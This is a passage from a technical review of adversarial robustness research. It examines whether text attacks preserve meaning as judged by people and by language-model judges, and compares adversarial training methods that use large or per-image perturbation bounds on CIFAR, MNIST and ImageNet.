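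The abstract says that around 90% of the examples either changed meaning or misled the annotators. But most of the rejected examples never reached an annotator. The automatic filters had already removed texts that failed to fool two other models and, for word-level attacks, texts with more than 15% of their words changed. The paper's detailed counts make it possible to calculate what happened to the word-level examples that people did see:

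| Task | Share of examples that reached people | Fewer than four agreed | Agreed on a different class | Kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 (sentiment) | 22% | 36% | 18% | 47% |
| MNLI (relation between sentences) | 19% | 45% | 26% | 29% |
| RTE (whether one text implies another) | 23% | 32% | 26% | 42% |
| QNLI (whether a sentence answers a question) | 18% | 52% | 18% | 30% |
| QQP (whether two questions are equivalent) | 15% | 37% | 31% | 32% |

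The last three columns are shares of the examples that people saw. Between 18% and 31% of these examples appeared to have moved into another class, even though at most 15% of their words had changed. Some of the disagreement isn't due to the attacks, since the workers' combined vote on unaltered examples differed from the official label 5% to 15% of the time, depending on the task. The table also doesn't show how people would have judged the examples that the filters removed.

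Misspellings changed the class less often than word replacements did. On the sentiment task, people agreed on a different class for about 4% of the examples they saw from TextBugger, which inserts typos, compared with 25% for SememePSO, which replaces words using a knowledge base. Readers can often work out the intended word from a misspelling, but a replacement gives them a different word to interpret.

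Hauser and colleagues report an even higher failure rate, but they tested whether substitutions preserved meaning and didn't show people complete texts. For each of the four attacks, they collected 100 substitutions with a few surrounding words. Ten workers rated, on a scale from 1 to 7, how strongly they agreed that each substitution preserved the meaning. A substitution counted as valid if its average rating was above 5 ("Somewhat Agree"). By this standard, 24% of TextFooler's substitutions were valid, compared with 13% for PWWS, 7% for BERT-Attack and 3% for BAE.

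They then treated an edited text as valid only if every substitution in it was valid. If *v* is the share of valid substitutions and *p*(*i*) is the probability that an attack changes *i* words, the estimated share of valid texts is

$$\sum_i p(i)\,v^i .$$

For TextFooler, this gives an estimate that 24% of texts with one changed word preserve the original meaning, compared with about 6% for two changed words and 1.4% for three. Averaged over the number of words each attack actually changes, the estimate is about 4% for TextFooler and 1% for BAE. The paper's finding that 96% to 99% of successful attacks do not preserve meaning is based on these averages.

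The formula assumes that substitutions are independent. Hauser and colleagues think this makes the estimate too favorable to the attacks, because people are probably less willing to accept several changes in one sentence. However, 96% to 99% is much too high as an estimate of how often the class changes. In one review, for example, TextFooler changed "some clever bits" to "some clever smithereens", which makes no sense but leaves the review's verdict the same.

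The wording of the question also affects the results. Morris et al. and Hauser et al. warn that people tend to call two long texts "similar" when they differ by only a few words, even if the meaning has changed. In *PromptRobust* (2023), five volunteers judged whether edited instructions for language models still had the same meaning, and found at least 85% acceptable. The attacks had been tuned to preserve meaning, which may also explain the better result. *How do humans perceive adversarial text?* (2023) surveyed 378 people about more than 3,000 texts and found that they recognised 60.3% of the adversarial ones as computer-altered, which measures how natural the texts seem rather than whether they kept their class.

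### Language models as judges

Human ratings are slow and expensive, so researchers increasingly use a language model to judge whether an edit preserved the meaning or the class. Sharma, Formento and Lomuscio (2026), in *Eliciting Intrinsic Hallucinations in LLMs via Semantically Equivalent Adversarial Attacks*, accept a reworded question only if the judge model finds that each version implies the other. Both directions are needed because a sentence can imply statements that don't imply it. For example, "This is the best film of the year" implies both that no film this year was better and that it was better than most, but only the first statement implies the original. Running this check at every step would take too much computation for attacks that generate thousands of candidates, so those attacks use sentence similarity during the search and the judge only at the end.

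*SECA* (2025) compared a similar model-based check with two human annotators. The model accepted every rewording that either annotator accepted, but one annotator rejected 23% of the rewordings that the model accepted and the other rejected 32%. Cohen's κ, which measures agreement beyond chance and equals 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.74 and 0.63 respectively, which the paper describes as reasonably strong. But in every disagreement the model accepted a change that a person rejected, so attacks checked this way will seem to preserve meaning more often than they do.

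Wang, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Truth or Twist?*, compared the judgments of 15 models with those of 90 people on whether edits meant to change a text's true class had done so. The best model's estimate of how often the class had changed differed from the human figure by 22.78 percentage points on average. On SNLI, people judged that all the sampled edits had changed the class, while the models' rates were 14 to 62 points lower. On film reviews, the models' rates were usually higher than people's. Opposite mistakes can cancel out in these overall rates, so agreement on individual texts may be worse.

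The models trained on the task's own data generally classified ordinary texts most accurately, but they often judged edited texts poorly. The models that agreed with people most often had not been trained on the task and came from a different family than the model that wrote the edits. Many of the judges were open models from 2024 and early 2025, so newer models may do better.

In *LBA* (Guo, Zhong and colleagues, 2026), the language model GPT-4o and ten volunteers gave much closer results. For texts from the paper's new attack, GPT-4o chose the original class for 66.2% of MR reviews and 91.9% of IMDB reviews, and the volunteers did so for 70.4% and 90.6%. They judged different sets of texts, because the attack was allowed more queries to the target classifier when it generated the volunteers' texts. Similar averages also don't show that GPT-4o and the volunteers agreed on individual reviews.

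Guo and colleagues also attacked a GPT-4o model and made it misclassify 72% of MR reviews and 51% of Yelp reviews. This illustrates the risk of using related models as judge and test subject. If both misclassify a harmless edit in the same way, researchers discard a real failure of the tested model because the judge's label suggests that the true class changed. If both miss a real class change, the tested model's unchanged label is counted as correct when it is now wrong. Both errors make the tested model look more robust than it is. If the two models were identical and always gave the same answer to the same text, the judge would reject every successful attack.

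An independent judge reduces this risk, but models from different developers can still share mistakes. Human labels also contain errors. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) notes that when a model disagrees with a human label, the model may be wrong, the label may be wrong, or the text may have more than one defensible reading. It proposes comparing how well the model agrees with people to how well people agree with each other, and checking whether both kinds of disagreement occur on the same texts. In *Truth or Twist?*, Cohen's κ between the human annotators was 0.55, so even a perfect judge would disagree with some of their labels.

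## Training experiments with large and example-specific bounds

If the bound exceeds an image's class-change distance ε*, adversarial training can teach the classifier a wrong label. The attack used in training tends to produce these mislabeled images because it maximizes the loss, and for a classifier that agrees with people, the perturbation with the highest loss is often one that changes the true class.

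Cheng, Lei and colleagues (2020) illustrate the problem in *CAT* using two groups of points that a straight line can separate with a margin of 1.75 on each side. Adversarial training with a bound of 1 finds nearly the right line. With a bound of 4, no line can keep that distance from all the points, so training fails on some of them and produces a much worse line.

### Doubling the usual bound

Addepalli and colleagues trained CIFAR-10 classifiers with perturbation bounds of 8/255 and 16/255. The table includes two variants of adversarial training, TRADES and AWP. TRADES trains the network to label unaltered images correctly and to give similar outputs when those images are perturbed. AWP also perturbs the network's weights during training.

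| Method and training bound | Accuracy on unaltered images | Robust accuracy at 8/255 | Robust accuracy at 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, 8/255 | 81.1% | 48.6% | 15.8% |
| Standard, 16/255 | 64.9% | 46.2% | 26.7% |
| TRADES, 8/255 | 80.5% | 49.4% | 19.3% |
| TRADES, 16/255 | 75.3% | 35.1% | 10.1% |
| AWP, 8/255 | 80.5% | 49.9% | 19.7% |
| AWP, 16/255 | 71.6% | 40.6% | 15.9% |

Addepalli and colleagues attribute the loss of ordinary accuracy to conflicting labels. This explanation fits standard training, which lost 16 points on unaltered images and gained 11 against attacks of 16/255. It doesn't fully explain the other two methods, which got worse even at the bound they were trained for. The test uses the same copied labels as the training, so a network that had learned wrong labels should have done better on it.

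Failed optimisation probably causes part of the damage. Shaeiri and colleagues found that adversarial training on MNIST stops making progress above a bound of about 0.35 if it starts from random weights. When they started from a network already trained at 0.3, five more passes through the data at 0.4 gave 90% robust accuracy at that bound. On CIFAR-10, the same method raised robust accuracy at 16/255 from 18% to 32%, but accuracy on unaltered images fell from 87% to 75%. When training continued at 32/255, accuracy on unaltered images fell to 33%.

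After training at a bound of 0.4, the MNIST network still labelled 98% of unaltered digits correctly, even though Tramèr and colleagues changed the true class of 88% of digits by hand within that bound. Training on wrong labels therefore need not lower accuracy on unaltered images, at least on a data set as clean as MNIST. Shaeiri and colleagues could even train at bounds of 0.5 and above, where every image can be turned into the same grey rectangle. No classifier can do better than guessing against worst-case perturbations that large, so the attack used in training must have failed to find the grey rectangle.

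### Label noise

Dong, Liu and Shang (2021) use a broader idea of a wrong label in *Label Noise in Adversarial Training*. They give each image a distribution over classes, such as 90% frog and 10% deer, and treat its label as a random draw from that distribution. A perturbation can shift the distribution, but the perturbed image keeps a label drawn from the old one. They measure the mismatch by the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between the two sets of probabilities. For example, a shift from 100% frog to 90% frog and 10% deer has a distance of 0.1.

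Label noise is the share of training examples whose assigned label differs from the true one, and on average it is at least as large as the mismatch. Suppose a training set contains 1,000 nearly identical frogs, and after perturbation each has a 10% probability of having the true label "deer". About 100 true labels would then be "deer", but all 1,000 images are still labeled "frog", so the noise is 10%.

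None of those frogs has passed its class-change distance, since "frog" is still the most probable class for each. Label noise in this sense can appear at bounds that preserve the true class, so finding it doesn't prove that a bound is too large.

For perturbations generated by an ideal classifier, one that outputs the true distribution, Dong and colleagues prove that the noise is at least

$$\frac{\varepsilon}{2}\,(1-q)\,\frac{\sigma_m}{L}\;-\;\frac{\varepsilon^2}{4}\,\sigma_M ,$$

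minus a sampling term that shrinks as the training set grows. Here *q* is the average probability of the assigned label on unaltered images, *L* limits how fast this probability can change, and σ<sub>m</sub> and σ<sub>M</sub> are its smallest and largest curvature within the ball. The first term grows in proportion to ε. The second grows faster, so the guaranteed amount of noise peaks at ε = (1 − *q*)σ<sub>m</sub>/(*L*σ<sub>M</sub>) and then falls, although the noise itself may keep rising. If every unaltered image is unambiguous, *q* is 1 and the formula guarantees nothing.

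The true label distribution for a perturbed photograph is unknown, so Dong and colleagues looked for the effects of label noise instead. Noisy labels can cause robust overfitting, a common problem in adversarial training in which the error on attacked test images starts to rise after a certain amount of training. On a sample of 5,000 CIFAR-10 images, the overfitting grew with the perturbation bound and vanished when the bound was small. With the bound fixed at 8/255, it was weaker for images that an ensemble of networks classified with high confidence.

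They also perturbed a training set once and trained on it in the ordinary way. Perturbations of 16/255 led to clear overfitting, but Gaussian noise didn't, even at 80/255. This suggests that the content of the perturbation matters, not just its size, but it doesn't show that people can see that content. A perturbation could give an image of a frog deer patterns that people can't see, like those Mouton and colleagues suspect in tissue images. The label "frog" would then be right for people but conflict with what the network detects.

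Hameed and Buesser (2022) write in *Boundary Adversarial Examples Against Adversarial Overfitting* that the cause of robust overfitting is still unclear, with some researchers blaming training examples with a large loss and others blaming those with a small loss.

To fix this, Dong and colleagues replace the copied label with a weighted average of the original label and the probabilities an adversarially trained network assigns to the perturbed image. On CIFAR-10, their automatic procedure gave the network's probabilities a weight of 0.8, leaving 0.2 for the original label. If the network assigns a perturbed frog 60% frog and 40% deer, the new label is 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 = 68% frog and 32% deer.

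With this change, robust accuracy at 8/255 peaked at 49.1% and was still 48.8% at the end of training. Without it, the figures were 47.4% and 41.4%. Final accuracy on unaltered images was similar, at 84.5% with the change and 84.9% without it. Dong and colleagues acknowledge that their adjustment improves the labels for the training set as a whole but can't do so image by image.

### A radius for each image

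Instead of changing the label, researchers can shrink the ball. Balaji, Goldstein and Hoffman (2019), in *Instance adaptive adversarial training*, argue that 8/255 is too large for some CIFAR-10 images and needlessly small for others. Their method stores a radius ε<sub>i</sub> for every training image and updates it each time the image comes up:

1. Attack the image with a bound slightly above the stored radius, ε<sub>i</sub> + γ. If the network still gives the right label, the proposed new radius is ε<sub>i</sub> + γ.
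2. Otherwise, attack it at ε<sub>i</sub>. If the network now gives the right label, the proposal is ε<sub>i</sub>.
3. If that attack succeeds too, the proposal is ε<sub>i</sub> − γ.
4. Move the stored radius part of the way towards the proposal, so that a single lucky attack has little effect.
5. Train on the image perturbed within the new radius. If the network gets the unaltered image wrong, train on the unaltered image instead.

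An untrained network's predictions are no better than chance, so nearly every attack would succeed at first and the radii would collapse. Balaji and colleagues therefore begin with a fixed bound, usually for ten passes through the CIFAR data. A smaller network trained without this stage reached 89.6% accuracy on unaltered images and 38.1% robust accuracy, compared with 87.3% and 41.2% with it.

The next table compares the method with fixed-bound training. The fixed bound is 8/255 for the CIFAR data sets and 16/255 for ImageNet. Robust accuracy is the accuracy under a 1,000-step attack with the same bound. The ImageNet attacks are easier to resist because each must make the model predict one randomly chosen class.

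| Data set and network | Unaltered, fixed | Unaltered, adaptive | Robust, fixed | Robust, adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 83.2% | 87.3% | 42.4% | 41.2% |
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet | 86.9% | 91.3% | 44.8% | 46.5% |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | 55.1% | 63.9% | 19.9% | 17.1% |
| CIFAR-100, WideResNet | 59.6% | 68.8% | 25.5% | 24.4% |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 51.0% | 62.7% | 35.8% | 22.7% |

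(Another table in the paper gives 90.7% instead of 91.3% for the second row.)

Lowering a fixed bound also raises ordinary accuracy, so a fair comparison needs more than one baseline. For the CIFAR data sets, Balaji and colleagues trained fixed-bound networks at every step from 1/255 to 8/255, and the adaptive networks had a better combination of ordinary accuracy and accuracy under attack than any of them. For ImageNet, they had only one baseline, trained at 16/255. The adaptive ResNet-50 did 10.6 points better than this baseline against attacks of 4/255 and 13.1 points worse against attacks of 16/255, but one would expect the same pattern from a smaller fixed bound.

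### What sets the radius in other methods

Ding, Sharma and colleagues (2018), in *MMA Training*, use the distance from an image to the classifier's decision boundary, called the margin. For an image the classifier gets right, the margin *d*<sub>θ</sub>(*x*) is the size of the smallest perturbation that makes it err. Max-margin training minimises

$$\sum_{\text{correct}}\max\{0,\;d_{\max}-d_\theta(x)\}\;+\;\beta\sum_{\text{wrong}}L(x),$$

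where β balances the two parts. The first sum rewards larger margins until they reach *d*<sub>max</sub>, and the second trains on misclassified images without perturbing them.

To find the margin, the method attacks the image at an initial size and then searches along that perturbation's direction for the point where the model's label changes. It trains on the image at that point, which pushes the boundary outwards. The training radius is therefore the current margin, which training keeps enlarging. Even if the boundary lies exactly at the class-change distance, the first sum still rewards moving it further out while the margin is below *d*<sub>max</sub>, and only competing examples hold it back.

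Cheng and colleagues' customized training starts every radius at zero. It attacks each image at the stored radius plus 0.005, and if the attack fails, the radius grows by that amount, up to 8/255. If the attack succeeds, the radius stays where it is, so it never shrinks. The label also becomes less certain as the radius grows:

$$\tilde y_i=(1-c\,\varepsilon_i)\,y_i+c\,\varepsilon_i\,u .$$

Here *u* is a randomly drawn distribution over the classes. With the paper's setting of *c* = 10, an image with the largest radius keeps about 69% of the weight on its original label. The remaining 31% is spread at random, so an image of a frog that has started to look like a deer gets no extra weight on "deer".

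Yang and Xu (2022), in *One Size Does NOT Fit All*, object to judging perturbed images with a classifier trained on perturbed images. Their data-adaptive method adds a second classifier, the calibration network, which learns only from unaltered images. For each perturbed image, *s* is the probability that this network gives its favourite class minus the probability it gives the original class. The new radius is

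$$\varepsilon_i^{\text{new}}=\min\Big\{\varepsilon,\ \frac{\rho}{s}\,\varepsilon_i\Big\}.$$

If the calibration network scores another class 0.4 above the true class on a perturbed image, a tolerance ρ of 0.1 cuts the image's radius to a quarter. A gap of 0.05 doubles the radius, up to the preset bound ε. In a search over settings on CIFAR-10, larger tolerances generally gave more robustness and less accuracy on unaltered images. The highest accuracy on unaltered images was 88.3%, and the highest against a one-step attack was 64.6%. A one-step attack is weak, so the second figure can't be compared with the robust accuracies above.

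| Method | Signal that sets the radius | Upper limit | Label of the perturbed image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instance-adaptive (Balaji and colleagues) | whether the network resists attacks near the stored radius | none in the algorithm | original |
| Max-margin (Ding and colleagues) | distance to the network's boundary | *d*<sub>max</sub> | original |
| Customized (Cheng and colleagues) | whether the network resists a slightly larger attack | 8/255 | less certain as the radius grows |
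| Data-adaptive (Yang and Xu) | preference of a second classifier trained on unaltered images | preset bound | original |

*Adaptive perturbation adversarial training* (Nie, Lin and colleagues, 2021) also targets the network's boundary but uses reinforcement learning to find it faster. On MNIST, the search ended close enough to the boundary for 96.8% of digits, compared with 85.2% for repeated halving. These figures don't show whether people would put a boundary in the same place.

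Cheng and colleagues collected the accuracies that researchers had reported for wide networks on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. Max-margin training had 84.4% accuracy on unaltered images and 47.2% under attack, compared with 87.3% and 52.7% for standard adversarial training. Their own method had 93.5% and 73.4%. These numbers come from different papers, which used attacks of different strength. The 73.4% figure overstates the network's robustness, because its accuracy was 61.9% under another attack, which directly raises the score of a wrong class above that of the right one. A variant trained with that kind of loss scored 71.7%, two points below the record that Bartoldson and colleagues set in 2024.

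Cheng and colleagues got more informative results when they removed parts of their method in a test on a smaller network. Neither the adaptive radius nor the uncertain labels raised robust accuracy much on its own, but combining them did.

### Changing the target at 16/255

Addepalli and colleagues keep a single bound of 16/255 but change the outputs the network is trained to produce. Their method, oracle-aligned training, works like ordinary adversarial training up to 12/255 and alternates between two kinds of perturbed image above that.

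For the first kind, the attack has to raise the loss while keeping the LPIPS distance from the original small, so the image should still look the same to people. The network should answer as it does for the original. For the second kind, an unrestricted attack may give the image features of another class. The target is then a mixture of the network's outputs for the original and for a more strongly perturbed version:

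$$\alpha f(x)+(1-\alpha)f(x+\hat\delta).$$

If the network gives the original image a 90% probability of "frog" and the strongly perturbed version 30%, the target is 78% when α is 0.8. This lets the network become less sure of "frog" as the image changes.

Addepalli and colleagues assume that large perturbations made with a robust network tend to look like the other class, and they use the network's output in place of the labelling oracle. They also use the network, with its weights averaged over training, to compute the LPIPS distance. They first tried a normally trained network, the usual choice for LPIPS, but it couldn't distinguish images that kept their class from images that didn't.

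The full method also includes a gradually rising bound, stronger image augmentation and other improvements. The table separates their effects from that of the changed target, using one type of network and one attack on CIFAR-10.

| Training | Unaltered images | Robust at 8/255 | Robust at 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AWP, best baseline | 80.5% | 50.1% | 19.7% |
| Oracle-aligned, without LPIPS or the changed target | 77.2% | 50.5% | 24.9% |
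| Oracle-aligned, complete | 80.2% | 51.4% | 22.7% |

The two oracle-aligned parts raise accuracy on unaltered images by three points but lower robust accuracy at 16/255 by two, so the gain at 16/255 comes from the other improvements. This trade-off is roughly what should happen if the network no longer predicts labels that the perturbation has made wrong, because the test still counts those labels as correct. The drop was only 0.9 points under a random-search attack, which Addepalli and colleagues consider less likely to change what people see. However, a milder form of training could produce the same pattern.

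On a wider network, the complete method raised accuracy from AWP's 56.2% to 58.0% at 8/255 and from 23.1% to 26.6% at 16/255, with no real change on unaltered images. The advantage was largest for high-contrast photographs. Addepalli and colleagues had judged by eye, from example images, that high-contrast photographs keep their class under larger perturbations than low-contrast ones, so they conclude that the extra robustness is desirable.

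### Excessive margins

Training with too large a bound should push the classifier's boundary too far from some images. In *Reducing Excessive Margin to Achieve a Better Accuracy vs. Robustness Trade-off*, Rade and Moosavi-Dezfooli (2022) found that adversarial training increases the margin, the distance from an image to the boundary, more than is warranted along certain adversarial directions, which lowers accuracy on unperturbed images. Their method, *Helper-Based Adversarial Training*, adds deliberately mislabelled examples to reduce this excess margin. *Towards the Desirable Decision Boundary by Moderate-Margin Adversarial Training* (2022) also found excessive margins and uses a teacher network to moderate them.

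Rade and Moosavi-Dezfooli report that a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 with their helper-based method reached 84.9% accuracy on unaltered images and 49.1% robust accuracy at a bound of 8/255. Addepalli and colleagues' TRADES baseline, which used the same type of network but different training settings, reached 80.5% and 49.4%. At a bound of 12/255, the helper-based method reached 79.3% and 33.5%.

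"Excessive" here means larger than is good for accuracy. A margin can also be excessive because it extends beyond ε*, where the true class changes, and only people can judge where that is. The two kinds of excess may often coincide, but a boundary can also cause errors on new photographs while every image between it and the original still shows a frog.

### Whose boundary is it?

The algorithm bases each image's adaptive radius on where the current network's prediction changes, without using human judgments. This radius equals the distance at which the true class changes only if the network already classifies perturbed images as people do. Balaji and colleagues interpret the radii as estimates of that distance. They show that images with small radii tend to look ambiguous and visibly change class at 16/255, while images with large radii hardly change.

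The radius can be much too small or much too large. For the pixel-adding classifier in Fawzi and colleagues' toy task, the radii would settle near 0.1, well below the class-change distance of 0.71. For Zhang and colleagues' certified digit classifier, attacks up to 0.4 provably fail on most digits, so the radii could grow large enough for people to see a different digit. In theory, an input-dependent bound is safe when it is a fraction of the distance to the true boundary, but these methods use the distance to the network's boundary instead.

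Training reinforces this circularity. A larger radius makes the network robust to larger perturbations, so the next attack is more likely to fail, which raises the radius again. A cap such as 8/255 stops this process, but choosing the cap poses the same problem as before. Yang and Xu's second classifier provides a check that is only partly independent, because it uses the robust network's features as input. If those features don't reflect a change from frog to deer, the second classifier can't detect it.

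Higher accuracy on unaltered images is weak evidence too, because other things change along with the radius. The instance-adaptive and max-margin methods both train on misclassified images without perturbing them, which probably helps ordinary accuracy regardless of the radii. Large bounds can also do harm without any conflict between labels. Cheng and colleagues trained networks at bounds of 0.01, 0.02 and 0.03, the last slightly below 8/255, and tested them all at 0.01. Every network could fit its labels, classifying more than 99% of the attacked training images correctly. But the networks trained at larger bounds generalised less well, and accuracy on attacked test images fell from 69.8% to 69.1% and then to 66.0%.

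Yang and Xu try to derive how perturbations that cross the class boundary reduce accuracy. In their model of two Gaussian classes, adversarial training makes the classifier behave as if the data varied equally in all directions, which lowers its accuracy when the data vary more in some directions than in others. But the formula for the resulting classifier doesn't contain the perturbation bound ε. At ε = 0, adversarial training is the same as ordinary training and should recover the best classifier, so the formula can't hold for very small bounds. It also doesn't connect the loss of accuracy to the perturbation size at which the true class changes.

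Varying the perturbation size might help for another reason. Teymourian and colleagues (2026) studied training with fast one-step attacks, which can suddenly fail, with accuracy under stronger attacks falling to almost zero. One network trained at 8/255 resisted one-step perturbations of 6/255 but often failed at 2/255, because it had adapted to the size used in training. They call this epsilon overfitting. Their method, SORA, keeps one bound per data set.

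SORA draws a different step for each pixel value, up to a maximum that depends on how straight the loss surface is. Teymourian and colleagues report that it prevents the collapse and gives higher accuracy on unaltered images than earlier fast methods. They also describe a 2025 method by Zhao and colleagues that chooses the step for each image from the similarity between random noise and the gradient. Both methods vary the perturbation to improve training, and neither tries to detect a change of class. An adaptive radius also varies the perturbation, so some of its benefit could come from the same effect on training, although Balaji and colleagues trained with ten-step attacks, which are less prone to the collapse.

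Wrong labels may still be part of the explanation, since Bartoldson and colleagues found them on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. To measure their effect, researchers could have people label perturbed training images, then train two otherwise identical networks, one with the labels copied from the original images and one with the labels people gave. Any difference in accuracy would come from the labels. Rauter and colleagues' experiment with 500 digits came close to this, but it added new images to the training set instead of correcting the labels of existing ones.
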